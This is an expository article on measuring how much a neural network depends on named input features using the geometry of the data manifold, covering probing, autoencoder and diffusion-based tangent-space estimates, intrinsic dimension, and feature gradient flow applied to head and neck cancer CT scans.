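# Measuring which input features a neural network depends on by using the geometry of the data manifold

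## What it means for a network to depend on a feature

Feature dependency is the degree to which a neural network's output or accuracy changes when someone changes or removes a property of the input, usually one that experts already have a name for. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, so a doctor who receives a network that classifies brain scans as patient or healthy will want to know whether hippocampal volume affects the classification. The doctor can't tell this by reading the network's weights, but can test it by changing the volume in a scan, keeping the scan realistic, and running the network again. Keeping the scan realistic is the hard part, and the methods for doing it use the geometry of the data.

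An image with $D$ pixels is a list of $D$ numbers, so it is a point $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^D$. The network is a function $g$ that turns $x$ into one score per class. A feature is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into a single number, such as a volume, an average brightness, or the ratio of a shape's length to its width. A single pixel or one column of a table can also be a feature. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) further requires $f$ to be differentiable, so that one can compute how $f$ changes with a small change in each pixel. The target feature is the one under test.

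### Correlated, readable, used

A network depends on a feature if the network's output changes when the feature changes. People easily confuse this with the feature being correlated with the label, or with the feature being something that can be determined from the input.

A feature can be correlated with the label and easy to read off the input even if the network doesn't depend on it. For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that nearly always have the same sign, and the network answers "yes" exactly when $x_1$ is positive. If its answers are usually correct, $x_2$ is correlated with the label. Anyone can also read $x_2$ directly off the input, but changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output.

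Correlation is a property of the data, not of any trained network. Alzheimer's patients have smaller hippocampi, but a given classifier may use hippocampal volume or some other trace of the disease. Readability can seem like stronger evidence because researchers look for the feature inside the network. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the feature.

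A network may encode a feature that is no use for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they kept only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help tell the classes apart. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers initialized the word vectors randomly instead, in networks trained on the full data, the probe's accuracy for that design fell to about 60%. In synthetic tasks, networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as noise. The past-tense experiment shows that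 tense was useless in training. This is slightly weaker than showing that the output would stay the same if a sentence's tense changed, which has to be tested by changing the tense.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) deleted a property from a language model's internal representation and measured how the model's performance on its main task changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the result as showing that how well a probe recovers a property does not track how much the property matters to the task.

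The confusion has practical consequences in medicine. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues) found that networks can detect a patient's race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. It also found race in the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such networks were at risk of using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) disputed that inference. The test freezes a disease network, replaces its last layer and trains the new layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the frozen features are sufficient to predict race with new weights, but the original last layer may combine them in a way that leaves race irrelevant to the diagnosis. In mammography, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction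 across imaging techniques* similarly found that classifiers built on three breast-density networks predicted race with 73% to 76% accuracy, whether or not the density network's training data varied in race.

### Ellipses in a space of pixels

Establishing dependency therefore requires changing the feature. A simple set of images shows what can go wrong. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* uses images of white ellipses on a black background, described by five varying numbers, two for position and one each for size, angle and aspect ratio. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, store similar images at 64 by 64 pixels. Each of these images takes up 4,096 numbers, although five are enough to draw the ellipse.

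The ambient space is the 4,096-dimensional space of all possible pictures, including television static. The pictures of ellipses form a five-dimensional set within it, called the data manifold. A manifold of dimension $d$ looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space from close up, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it, but it may curve over larger distances. This one curves considerably. For example, the point halfway between a picture of an ellipse on the left and a picture of an ellipse on the right is the average of their pixels, which shows two grey ellipses and is therefore not on the manifold.

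An ellipse picture can be changed slightly in five independent ways and still show an ellipse. These five directions span the tangent space at that point on the manifold. Changes that stay on the manifold are called on-manifold, and all others are off-manifold. Nearly every direction is off-manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) note in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that a random direction in $D$ dimensions has on average only about $\sqrt{d/D}$ of its length in a $d$-dimensional tangent space. For the ellipses, that is $\sqrt{5/4096}$, or about 3.5%.

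A gradient is no random direction, so one might hope that it does better. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the pixels is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, and following it looks like the obvious way to raise an aspect ratio. One can work out what it does. The usual computation treats brightness as mass and divides the spread of that mass along the ellipse's long axis, $\lambda_1$, by its spread along the short axis, $\lambda_2$. For a pixel $p$ at distance $s_p$ from the centre along the long axis and $t_p$ along the short one, differentiation gives

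$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \frac{f}{m}\left(\frac{s_p^2}{\lambda_1} - \frac{t_p^2}{\lambda_2}\right),$$

where $m$ is the total brightness of the picture. The expression grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so the biggest changes fall on the black background near the edge of the frame. A step along the gradient lays a grey haze beyond the two tips of the ellipse, dims its flanks and pushes the background beside them below black. The computed ratio goes up. The outline has not moved, and the result is a smear. When a real ellipse becomes slightly longer and thinner, by contrast, only the pixels on its outline change.

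The network's output for the smear is weak evidence about how aspect ratio affects its output for ellipses, because training and testing on ellipses fix its behaviour only on ellipses. Let $h$ be any smooth function that equals zero on every ellipse picture. The networks $g$ and $g+h$ give the same output for every ellipse, so they have the same accuracy, but their outputs for the smear can differ by any amount.

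### Moving along the manifold

For ellipses, a short program can redraw the picture with a new aspect ratio. Nobody has such a program for brain scans, so one must learn the manifold from examples, commonly with a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder $\psi$ compresses an image to a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder $\phi$ turns the code back into an image. The networks are trained to make the rebuilt image resemble the original. The space of codes is called the latent space, and the images that the decoder can produce serve as the estimate of the data manifold. For ellipses, a code of five numbers could in principle be enough, but each number may be a blend of position, size, angle and aspect ratio rather than a measure of just one of them.

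A small change to the code now produces a small change in the image, and if the decoder has learned well, the changed image is still an ellipse. The decoder's Jacobian $J(z)$ is the matrix of these rates of change, with one row for each pixel and one column for each number in the code $z$, so for the ellipses it is 4,096 by 5. Column $j$ lists how fast every pixel changes as the $j$-th number increases. If that number controlled horizontal position, its column would be positive along one side of the ellipse, negative along the other and zero elsewhere. Each column is a direction in ambient space tangent to the decoder's output, and if no column is a linear combination of the others, together they span the tangent space of the estimated manifold. Standard software computes the columns by backpropagation, the same procedure used to train the network.

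The Jacobian also repairs the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the feature with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z f(\phi(z)) = J(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f(\phi(z)).$$

Each entry on the left is the dot product of the pixel gradient with one column of $J$. Any part of the pixel gradient perpendicular to every column, such as the haze at the edge of the frame, contributes nothing to these entries.

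### What the user has to decide

Measuring a dependency this way requires several choices, and different choices can give different answers for the same network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide the credit for a single output among the input's features, and concludes that no such method is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5.

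Whether something counts as on-manifold depends on how the manifold is estimated. An estimate that uses a very short code may lose details that the network relies on. With a very long code, restricting to the manifold excludes little or nothing. Bordt and colleagues point out that when the code has as many numbers as the image has pixels, even a random vector lies wholly in the tangent space.

Dependence can be measured by reading gradients or by moving the inputs. A gradient describes how the output responds to an infinitesimal change at one input. If a network switches its answer sharply at some aspect ratio, the gradient may be close to zero at most ellipses, even though aspect ratio decides every answer. Moving the inputs a larger distance detects this dependence, but it relies on the decoder being accurate over that whole distance. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by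 Collapsing Feature Dimensions* gave every test ellipse the same aspect ratio in a task where nothing else separated the two classes, and accuracy fell from 0.872 to 0.494, about the level of guessing.

The effect of changing one feature depends on what happens to the others. In the toy network with $x_1$ and $x_2$, an interventional change to $x_2$ holds $x_1$ fixed and leaves the output the same. A conditional change lets $x_1$ follow $x_2$ as it does in the data, and the output flips. Each result is the correct answer to a different question. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent of one another, which they seldom are in real images.

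The result also needs a control. Any change to a test image can lower a network's accuracy, so a drop is evidence of dependence only if it is larger than the drop from a comparable change that should not matter. *Amnesic Probing* includes such a control, which removes the same number of directions from the representation as the main experiment but selects them at random.

### The manifold hypothesis

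The ellipses were constructed to lie on a manifold, but for photographs and scans we have to assume that one exists. This assumption, called the manifold hypothesis, is that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension.

There is decent evidence that natural images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension $d$ of image datasets from distances between neighbouring images, using the fact that the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, they obtained between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they obtained 7 to 13. They also tested the estimator on artificial dog pictures from a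 generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. This is a good check on the estimator, but it doesn't test the hypothesis about natural images, which Pope and colleagues themselves call controversial, because the generator's pictures have low dimension by construction. Studies of small image patches give more direct support. *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026) recounts earlier work on three-by-three-pixel patches from natural photographs, which found that the common high-contrast patches cluster around a two-dimensional surface of patches showing straight edges.

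The exact dimension is uncertain because different estimators give very different values. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only two camera angles and the lighting vary, so the dimension should be three. The estimates ranged from 3.49 to 25.71. For images of the digit 1, they ranged from 7.92 to 84.66. One estimator produced both of the highest values, but without it the highest estimates are still 10.05 and 15.41.

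*Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits onto some smooth two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion if the surface can have any shape. Besides low dimension, the manifold hypothesis therefore needs limits on how sharply the manifold bends and how close it comes to touching itself, or it has no content. Koulakis and Seibold observe that nobody can check how far real data meet these limits directly. They found bending and closeness awkward to measure even for pictures of ellipses. With the pictures fixed at 64 by 64 pixels, taking finer steps in position and angle made the curvature estimates oscillate, because neighbouring pictures then differed mainly in how the ellipse's edge fell on the pixel grid.

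Another objection is that the data may not form a manifold, which must have the same dimension everywhere and no branches. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that most real data are low-dimensional but violate this requirement. For example, three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (von Rohrscheidt and Rieck, 2022) gives the example of a ring-shaped tube pinched shut at one point, and offers a score that flags such points in a dataset. The pinch has no proper tangent space, so a measurement that relies on one has no clear meaning there.

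The objection that most directly affects autoencoders comes from Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that image datasets consist of several separate manifolds of differing dimension, roughly one for each class. Estimated dimensions varied widely between classes in five of the six datasets they examined, all except a set of house numbers. To test for separateness, they compared one autoencoder-type generator trained on all of the data with separate generators trained on one class each, using equal computation. On MNIST the separate generators scored better on image quality (13.5 against 19.1, where lower is better). Generators trained on random splits of the data scored 23.7, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the separate generators did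 worse, which the researchers attribute to too few images per class.

A single generator is poorly suited to disconnected data because a continuous decoder that takes its codes from one connected region provably produces only one connected set of images. If the 2s and the 8s are truly separate, the decoder must also produce images between them that are neither digit. A path through latent space can pass through these images while every point on it counts as on-manifold.

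## Estimating the data manifold

If a hospital fits a generative model to a few thousand brain scans, that model determines which changes to a scan count as on-manifold. If the model can't generate small lesions, no on-manifold change will add or remove one, even if the classifier relies heavily on them.

### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder is trained only to decode the codes of its training images, so a point between those codes may decode to static. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, fills these gaps by adding noise to the codes during training.

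For each image $x$, the encoder outputs $k$ means $\mu_j$ and $k$ standard deviations $\sigma_j$ instead of a single code. The training procedure then draws a code at random, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where each $\epsilon_j$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder turns this code into an image $\phi(z)$. The noise is new on every pass, so the decoder has to produce nearly the same image from every code close to the means. The codes of all the images together should follow a fixed distribution, the prior, which is usually a standard normal distribution in $k$ dimensions. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average over all images of

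$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\phi(z)\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

The squared error is small when the rebuilt image matches the original. The sum (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the codes for this one image depart from the prior. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, but then the code contains no information about the image. The constants $s$ and $\beta$ set the relative weight of the two terms, and the original version uses $\beta=1$.

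Under this exchange rate, a trained model with a linear decoder keeps a direction of variation only if the variance of the data along it exceeds $\beta s^2$, and replaces all other variation with the average. Suppose $\beta s^2 = 0.05$. A change in lighting that shifts 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each (one standard deviation) has a variance of $1000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$, so the model keeps it. A lesion that shifts four pixels by the same amount has a variance of 0.04, so the model drops it. Real decoders are not linear, but they are under the same pressure to drop features that change few pixels or change them only slightly, regardless of whether those features matter for a diagnosis.

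### Tangent directions from the decoder

Backpropagation is a slow way to compute the decoder's Jacobian $J(z)$, whose columns are the tangent directions. Each pass computes the rate of change of one output with respect to every input, which gives one row of $J$. The ellipse decoder has 4,096 outputs, so it would need 4,096 passes. Forward-mode differentiation computes the rate of change of every output with respect to one input, which gives one column per pass. The ellipse decoder has five inputs, so five passes are enough.

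*Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) used only backpropagation and took the tangent directions to be the rows of the Jacobian of the encoder, which has only $k$ outputs. This is an approximation even if the encoder inverts the decoder perfectly. The encoder's Jacobian $J_\psi$ then satisfies $J_\psi J = I$, but so do many other matrices, and only $(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$ has all its rows in the tangent space. If the encoder's output changes when haze appears at the edge of the frame, the rows will contain haze.

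The columns of $J$ are rarely perpendicular. If two code numbers both mainly lengthen the ellipse, their columns point in nearly the same direction, and adding up a vector's projections onto each column would count that direction twice. Replacing the columns with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space avoids this. One way to find these vectors is the decomposition $J = QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are the new vectors. The on-manifold part of any vector $v$ is then $QQ^\top v$.

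A singular value decomposition of $J$ also gives perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the image moves for a unit step of the code. If a singular value is near zero, the decoder has stopped using that part of the code. The corresponding direction is then mostly numerical error, and rescaling it to unit length would make it count as much as a real one. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* therefore recommends keeping only the dominant directions. Because a separate decomposition for every image takes a lot of computation, it trained another pair of networks to compress the code to ten numbers and took the tangent directions from those.

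### Making images that lie on the estimated manifold

A real scan never lies exactly on the decoder's output, so there is no exact tangent space at that scan. Bordt and colleagues address this by changing the dataset in two ways.

In the generative set-up, the researchers train a variational autoencoder on an existing dataset, draw new codes from the prior and decode them. Every new image lies on the decoder's output, so the tangent space there is known exactly. The new images have no labels, so they also train a labelling network to predict the original images' labels from their reconstructions. For handwritten digits at 32 by 32 pixels, with a code of ten numbers, this network matched the true labels of the test images 96% of the time. They then kept each new digit with a probability equal to the square of the network's confidence, which removed many of the unclear ones.

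The drawback is that the classifier under study has to be trained on artificial images, so the results apply to that classifier and not to one a hospital already owns. The set-up also needs a model that generates good images from a short code, but Bordt and colleagues point out that the best variational autoencoders need codes nearly as long as the images.

For photographs and medical images they use the reconstructive set-up, which passes each real image through an autoencoder and keeps the output with the original label. The code had 144 numbers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 7,168 for chest X-rays of 57,344 pixels. The labels are now genuine, but they may no longer fit the images. For example, an X-ray that loses its faint signs of pneumonia in reconstruction is still labelled "pneumonia". This is still the set-up to use for an existing classifier, because one can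 compare the classifier's accuracy on the reconstructions with its accuracy on the originals.

### Why the code must be short

With a code of $k$ numbers, a random direction has about $\sqrt{k/D}$ of its length in the tangent space. We can draw a random direction as a vector of $D$ independent standard normal entries. Its distribution is the same after any rotation, so we can rotate the space until the $k$ tangent directions are the first $k$ axes. The squared length within the tangent space is then the sum of the first $k$ squared entries, which is on average $k/D$ of the total. Taking the square root gives the share of the length.

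For the digits, with $k=10$ and $D=1024$, the share is about 0.1. A gradient with 40% of its length in the tangent space is therefore far better aligned with the manifold than chance would make it. For the X-rays the same 40% would mean almost nothing, because $\sqrt{7168/57344}$ is about 0.35. (Bordt and colleagues print 0.20 for this dataset, which doesn't fit the dimensions they give.)

The baseline also depends on resolution. Bordt and colleagues enlarged their digits to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which leaves $k$ at ten but lowers the baseline to 0.012. Although the digits were the same, the fraction in the tangent space fell for every explanation method they tried. Fractions from different datasets are therefore only comparable after accounting for the baseline.

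### Alternatives to the autoencoder

Local principal component analysis estimates the tangent space at an image without a neural network. It finds the image's nearest neighbours in the dataset, then the few perpendicular directions that account for most of the differences between them. These directions span the estimated tangent space. The method works if the neighbours are close enough for the manifold between them to be nearly flat, and numerous enough to show every direction along it. Meeting both conditions is hard when the manifold has many dimensions. On a ten-dimensional manifold, halving the radius of the neighbourhood while keeping the same number of neighbours takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data.

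A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which serves as the decoder, against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The images tend to be sharper than an autoencoder's because the generator isn't trained with a squared error, which favors averaged images. However, there is no encoder, so placing a given scan on the manifold requires training one separately. Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Landing with the Score*, note that neither this generator nor an autoencoder's decoder always gives proper local coordinates. For instance, two different codes may produce the same image.

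Normalising flows avoid both problems by making every step of the network invertible. Each image then has exactly one code, and decoding it returns the image without loss. But an invertible network needs as many code numbers as pixels, so $k=D$ and the tangent space is the whole ambient space. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, offer a way to shorten the list afterwards. They score code number $j$ by

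$$H_j = \tfrac12\,(1+\ln 2\pi) + \mathbb{E}_z \ln \lVert J_j(z)\rVert ,$$

where $J_j$ is the $j$-th column of the Jacobian. The score is high if changing that number changes the image a lot on average, and one can treat the low-scoring numbers as noise. For normally distributed data this amounts to ranking principal components by variance.

The ranking only helps if each code number has the same role everywhere. Galperin and Köthe illustrate this with points scattered along two crescents in the plane. Three flows can be equally accurate for these points. In one, the first code number gives the position along either crescent and the second gives the position across it, so their scores differ clearly. In another, the two numbers swap roles between the crescents, so they get similar scores and neither can be dropped.

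### Tangent directions from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Saito and Matsubara (2025) point out in *Be Tangential to Manifold* that these models have no low-dimensional latent code to differentiate, because the noise they start from has as many dimensions as the image. Estimates of the manifold's geometry therefore have to come from the denoising process.

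A diffusion model approximates the score $s(x,\sigma)=\nabla_x \ln p_\sigma(x)$, where $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of the data after adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Close to the manifold, the noisy data thin out roughly like $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$ with the distance $r$ from it. Writing $\pi(x)$ for the nearest point on the manifold, differentiation gives $s(x,\sigma) \approx (\pi(x)-x)/\sigma^2$, and so

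$$x+\sigma^2 s(x,\sigma)\;\approx\;\pi(x), \qquad I+\sigma^2\,\nabla_x s(x,\sigma)\;\approx\;P_T(x),$$

where $P_T$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent space. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that both approximations become exact as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. In terms of ellipses, denoising removes a grey haze, since this is a displacement away from the manifold, but leaves a slight lengthening alone, since the result is another ellipse. Anyone who wants the on-manifold part of a single feature's gradient doesn't need the whole $D$-by-$D$ matrix, only its product with that gradient, which takes one pass of differentiation.

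An earlier method, from Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, avoids derivatives of the score. It adds slight noise to an image $4D$ times, computes the score at each noisy copy and applies a singular value decomposition to the results. This takes 16,384 evaluations of the network for a 64-by-64 picture. The scores all point back towards the manifold, so the large singular values belong to directions perpendicular to it. The remaining directions span the tangent space, and counting them gives its dimension. The method separates the large values from the rest at the biggest drop between neighbouring values, whereas *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) found the biggest ratio more reliable.

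On real data, the singular values of the score's Jacobian separate less cleanly than the theory suggests. Saito and Matsubara observe that none are exactly zero, that there is only a gap between small and large values, and that this gap becomes moderate at the noise levels where people use the model. The network may also be inaccurate when there is too little noise.

*GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) again uses principal components, but generates the neighbours with a diffusion model. It slightly perturbs an image's starting noise, generates a new image from each perturbed copy and analyses the differences. With ten copies, setup took 8.4 seconds, against 20.4 for a method based on the denoiser's Jacobian, and each later edit took 0.5 seconds instead of 18.6. Its estimate was also closer to the true tangent on points along a parabola, where the tangent is known. The paper proves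 a bound on how far the estimated directions can deviate from the tangent space. The bound grows with the manifold's curvature and with the generated images' distance from the manifold.

This guarantee is enough for editing pictures but not for measuring feature dependency, because it limits how wrong the directions are, not how many are missing. Ten copies yield at most nine directions once their average is subtracted. If the manifold has a hundred dimensions, the direction in which the target feature changes may not be among those nine, and the network will then appear not to depend on the feature.

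The best check on the score-based approach comes from robot arms, where engineers can calculate the manifold. Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026), in *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*, trained diffusion models on the joint angles that satisfy a constraint, such as keeping the hand in a given plane. They tried seven constraints on each of two arms, with solution sets of zero to six dimensions. The method of Stanczuk and colleagues found the right dimension in all thirteen cases where the true dimension was above zero. Local principal component analysis mostly underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the dimension increased. The arms have only six or seven joints, so this result is only weak evidence that the method would work on scans with a million voxels.

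### What goes wrong, and how it shows

Reconstructions trained with squared error lose detail because averages minimise that error. If a pixel is white in half of the images that share a code and black in the other half, the best single guess is grey, so edges blur and fine texture vanishes. Subtracting the reconstruction from the original shows what was lost. Uniform speckle in the difference is harmless, but visible vessels or tissue borders mean that the code omits them. Sharper models can hide the same fault by replacing real detail with plausible false detail, which the subtraction also reveals.

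**Missing rare cases.** A condition present in one scan in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of the training loss, so a model can fail to learn it and still have a low average reconstruction error. Detecting this requires computing the error separately for each diagnosis, scanner and age group, and checking whether the model reconstructs unusual scans as ordinary ones. A generative adversarial network without an encoder can't be tested this way, and it may leave out a whole type of image even when all the images it produces look convincing.

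**Bridges between separate parts.** *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) trained a single generator on points from several separate line segments. The output was one connected shape that covered the segments and the empty space between them. Holes in the data cause a similar problem. Zhang (2019), in *Data Interpolations in Deep Generative Models under Non-Simply-Connected Manifold Topology*, notes that the shortest path through a model's output often crosses a hole, and proposes penalising paths through low-probability regions so that they go around the hole.

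The decoder has to cover the whole distance between the 2s and the 8s within a thin stretch of latent space, so the image changes very fast along a bridge and the Jacobian is unusually large there. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes a method that rejects generated images where the Jacobian is this large. It also lists the structural remedy of training a separate model on each class or cluster. In a small example by Brown and colleagues, separate variational autoencoders recovered two separate pieces of data on the same computing budget as a single one, but still got their dimensions wrong.

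Splitting the model by class has a drawback for testing a classifier, because no path then connects the classes. That may be appropriate for digits, but Alzheimer's disease develops gradually, so there are realistic scans between healthy and diseased. A model split by diagnosis would exclude these scans, on which the classifier's behaviour is most informative.

The length of an autoencoder's code is a guess about the manifold's dimension, and the guess can be wrong. For MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 13 to 14 dimensions from distances between neighbours, 38 from local principal components, 706 from a linear method, and between 66 (for the digit 1) and 152 (for the digit 9) from their diffusion model. They then trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 and 38 and levelled off near 152. Their method was also close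 on artificial images with 100 true dimensions, where it gave 98 and the neighbour-distance method gave 35 to 40. This is good evidence that neighbour distances underestimate the dimension of complex data, including in the widely cited figures of Pope and colleagues, which rely on them.

The levelling-off point is a practical guide to choosing the code length for any dataset. If the code is too short, a longer one would still reduce the error, and if it is too long, there are singular values near zero. *ManifoldGD* (2026), a method for generating small training sets, found the same two problems with local principal components. Using fewer than three directions left out valid changes, and using more than three included noise.

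The number of samples needed to estimate a manifold depends mainly on its dimension. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 artificial 28-by-28-pixel images of known underlying dimension. Results were consistently better for images with ten underlying dimensions than for images with a hundred, and the gap widened slightly as the data increased. When data is scarce, local methods have too few neighbours to work with, and *ManifoldGD* reports unreliable tangent spaces on a hundred-class set of photographs for this reason.

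If a trained model has not generalised, its reconstruction error and estimated geometry can differ between training images and held-out images. Rogel Garcia and colleagues compare the estimated dimension at training and held-out points, and treat a gap as a sign that the model has not generalised. Refitting the model on the same data is a further control, since tangent directions that change between fits can't be a property of the data.

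### Tables and text

Everything so far assumes that an input can change by a small amount. In a table of patients, this holds for age or blood pressure but not for blood group. The usual encoding gives each group its own column with a 1 or a 0. A point halfway between A and B would have 0.5 in both columns, which no patient has. Each combination of categories therefore has its own piece of manifold. Within a piece, the tangent directions run along the continuous columns. Changing a category means jumping to another piece, so one has to evaluate the full change rather than a small step.

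Columns in a table can also have different units, whereas pixels all measure brightness. This matters because projecting a vector onto the tangent space depends on which directions are perpendicular, and converting height from metres to centimetres changes that. Scaling every column to the same variance is a reasonable convention, but not the only possible one. The gradient with respect to the code depends on the scale of the code, not on the units of the columns.

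Tables also often have few columns. With twelve columns and a six-number code, a random vector already has about $\sqrt{6/12}$, or 71%, of its length in the tangent space. Restricting changes to the manifold is most useful when columns depend on each other, as when body mass index is calculated from height and weight. Changing only the index produces an impossible patient, and a good model of the manifold excludes that change.

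Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so each sentence is an isolated point, where the tangent space has dimension zero. Language models convert each word or word fragment into a vector, and one can differentiate with respect to these vectors, but a small step from the vector for "good" gives a vector that matches no word. One option is to use an autoencoder that decodes points in a continuous latent space into whole sentences. Nearby points may decode to the same sentence or to sentences with different meanings, so one has to measure the feature again on the decoded text. The other option is to work on the network's internal activations, which are continuous, as *Amnesic Probing* did. The manifold then consists of activations, and the result shows whether the network's later layers use what the activations encode about the feature. This is a narrower question than whether the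 output changes when someone rewrites the sentence.

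## Reading dependency from gradients along the manifold

The dependency test that takes the least computation compares the network's gradient with the target feature's gradient at the same image, without changing any inputs. If the small change that raises a tumour's aspect ratio fastest also raises the network's output, the network is sensitive to aspect ratio at that image. The comparison requires one backward pass through the network and one through the formula for the feature.

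### Feature gradient flow

Jin, Garneau and Fletcher (2022), in *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version of this test that works in ambient space. Take a classifier with two classes and a single output $g(x)$. The inputs with the same output as $x$ form a level set, a surface with one dimension fewer than the ambient space, and moving along it leaves the output constant. The one remaining direction is perpendicular to the surface, and it is the direction of the gradient $\nabla g$. (With $K$ classes there are $K-1$ such directions, because the class probabilities must sum to one.) The feature $f$ has level sets too. If the two gradients lie along the same line, then to first order the output changes only when the feature does. The score is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

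$$S(x)=\left(\frac{\langle\nabla g(x),\nabla f(x)\rangle}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}\right)^2 .$$

Squaring removes the sign, since a feature that lowers the output matters as much as one that raises it.

For several features, let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are their gradients. The part of the network's gradient that some weighted sum of these rows can reproduce is

$$\nabla g_{\parallel}=A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}A\,\nabla g,$$

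and the joint score is $\lVert\nabla g_{\parallel}\rVert^2/\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$. With one feature this is the squared cosine again. The single scores add up to the joint score if the feature gradients are perpendicular, but otherwise they may not. Suppose two features have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ and the network's gradient is $(0,1)$. The single scores are 0 and about 0.01, yet the joint score is 1, because the network responds to the difference between the features.

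All of this describes a single point. To cover more ground, Jin and colleagues follow the network's gradient from the image to the decision boundary, along a path $\gamma$ with $\gamma'(t)=\nabla g(\gamma(t))$, and compute

$$F(x)=\frac{\int_0^T\lVert\nabla g_{\parallel}(\gamma(t))\rVert^2\,dt}{\int_0^T\lVert\nabla g(\gamma(t))\rVert^2\,dt}.$$

By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$ along this path. The denominator is therefore the total change in output between the image and the boundary, and $F$ is the share of that change due to the part of the gradient that the features account for.

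### The head and neck cancer test

The data were CT scans of 298 patients with head and neck cancer, 40 of whom developed distant metastases. Each input image was the slice with the largest cross-section of the tumour, with everything outside the tumour set to black. A small convolutional network learned to predict metastasis from the images of 209 patients. On the other 89, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.681, where guessing gives 0.5. The features were the total brightness, the extent of the tumour (how far its brightness spreads around its centre) and the logarithm of its aspect ratio.

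| Feature | Score at the image | Score along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00082 | 0.00084 |
| Extent | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Log aspect ratio | 0.013 | 0.0041 |
| All three jointly | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One random feature | 0.0000036 | 0.0000044 |
| Three random features jointly | 0.000012 | 0.000011 |

The random feature is a sum of the pixels with weights drawn from a normal distribution. All three real features score higher than it at $p<10^{-3}$, and Jin and colleagues conclude that these scores, though small, are large for an input of this dimension.

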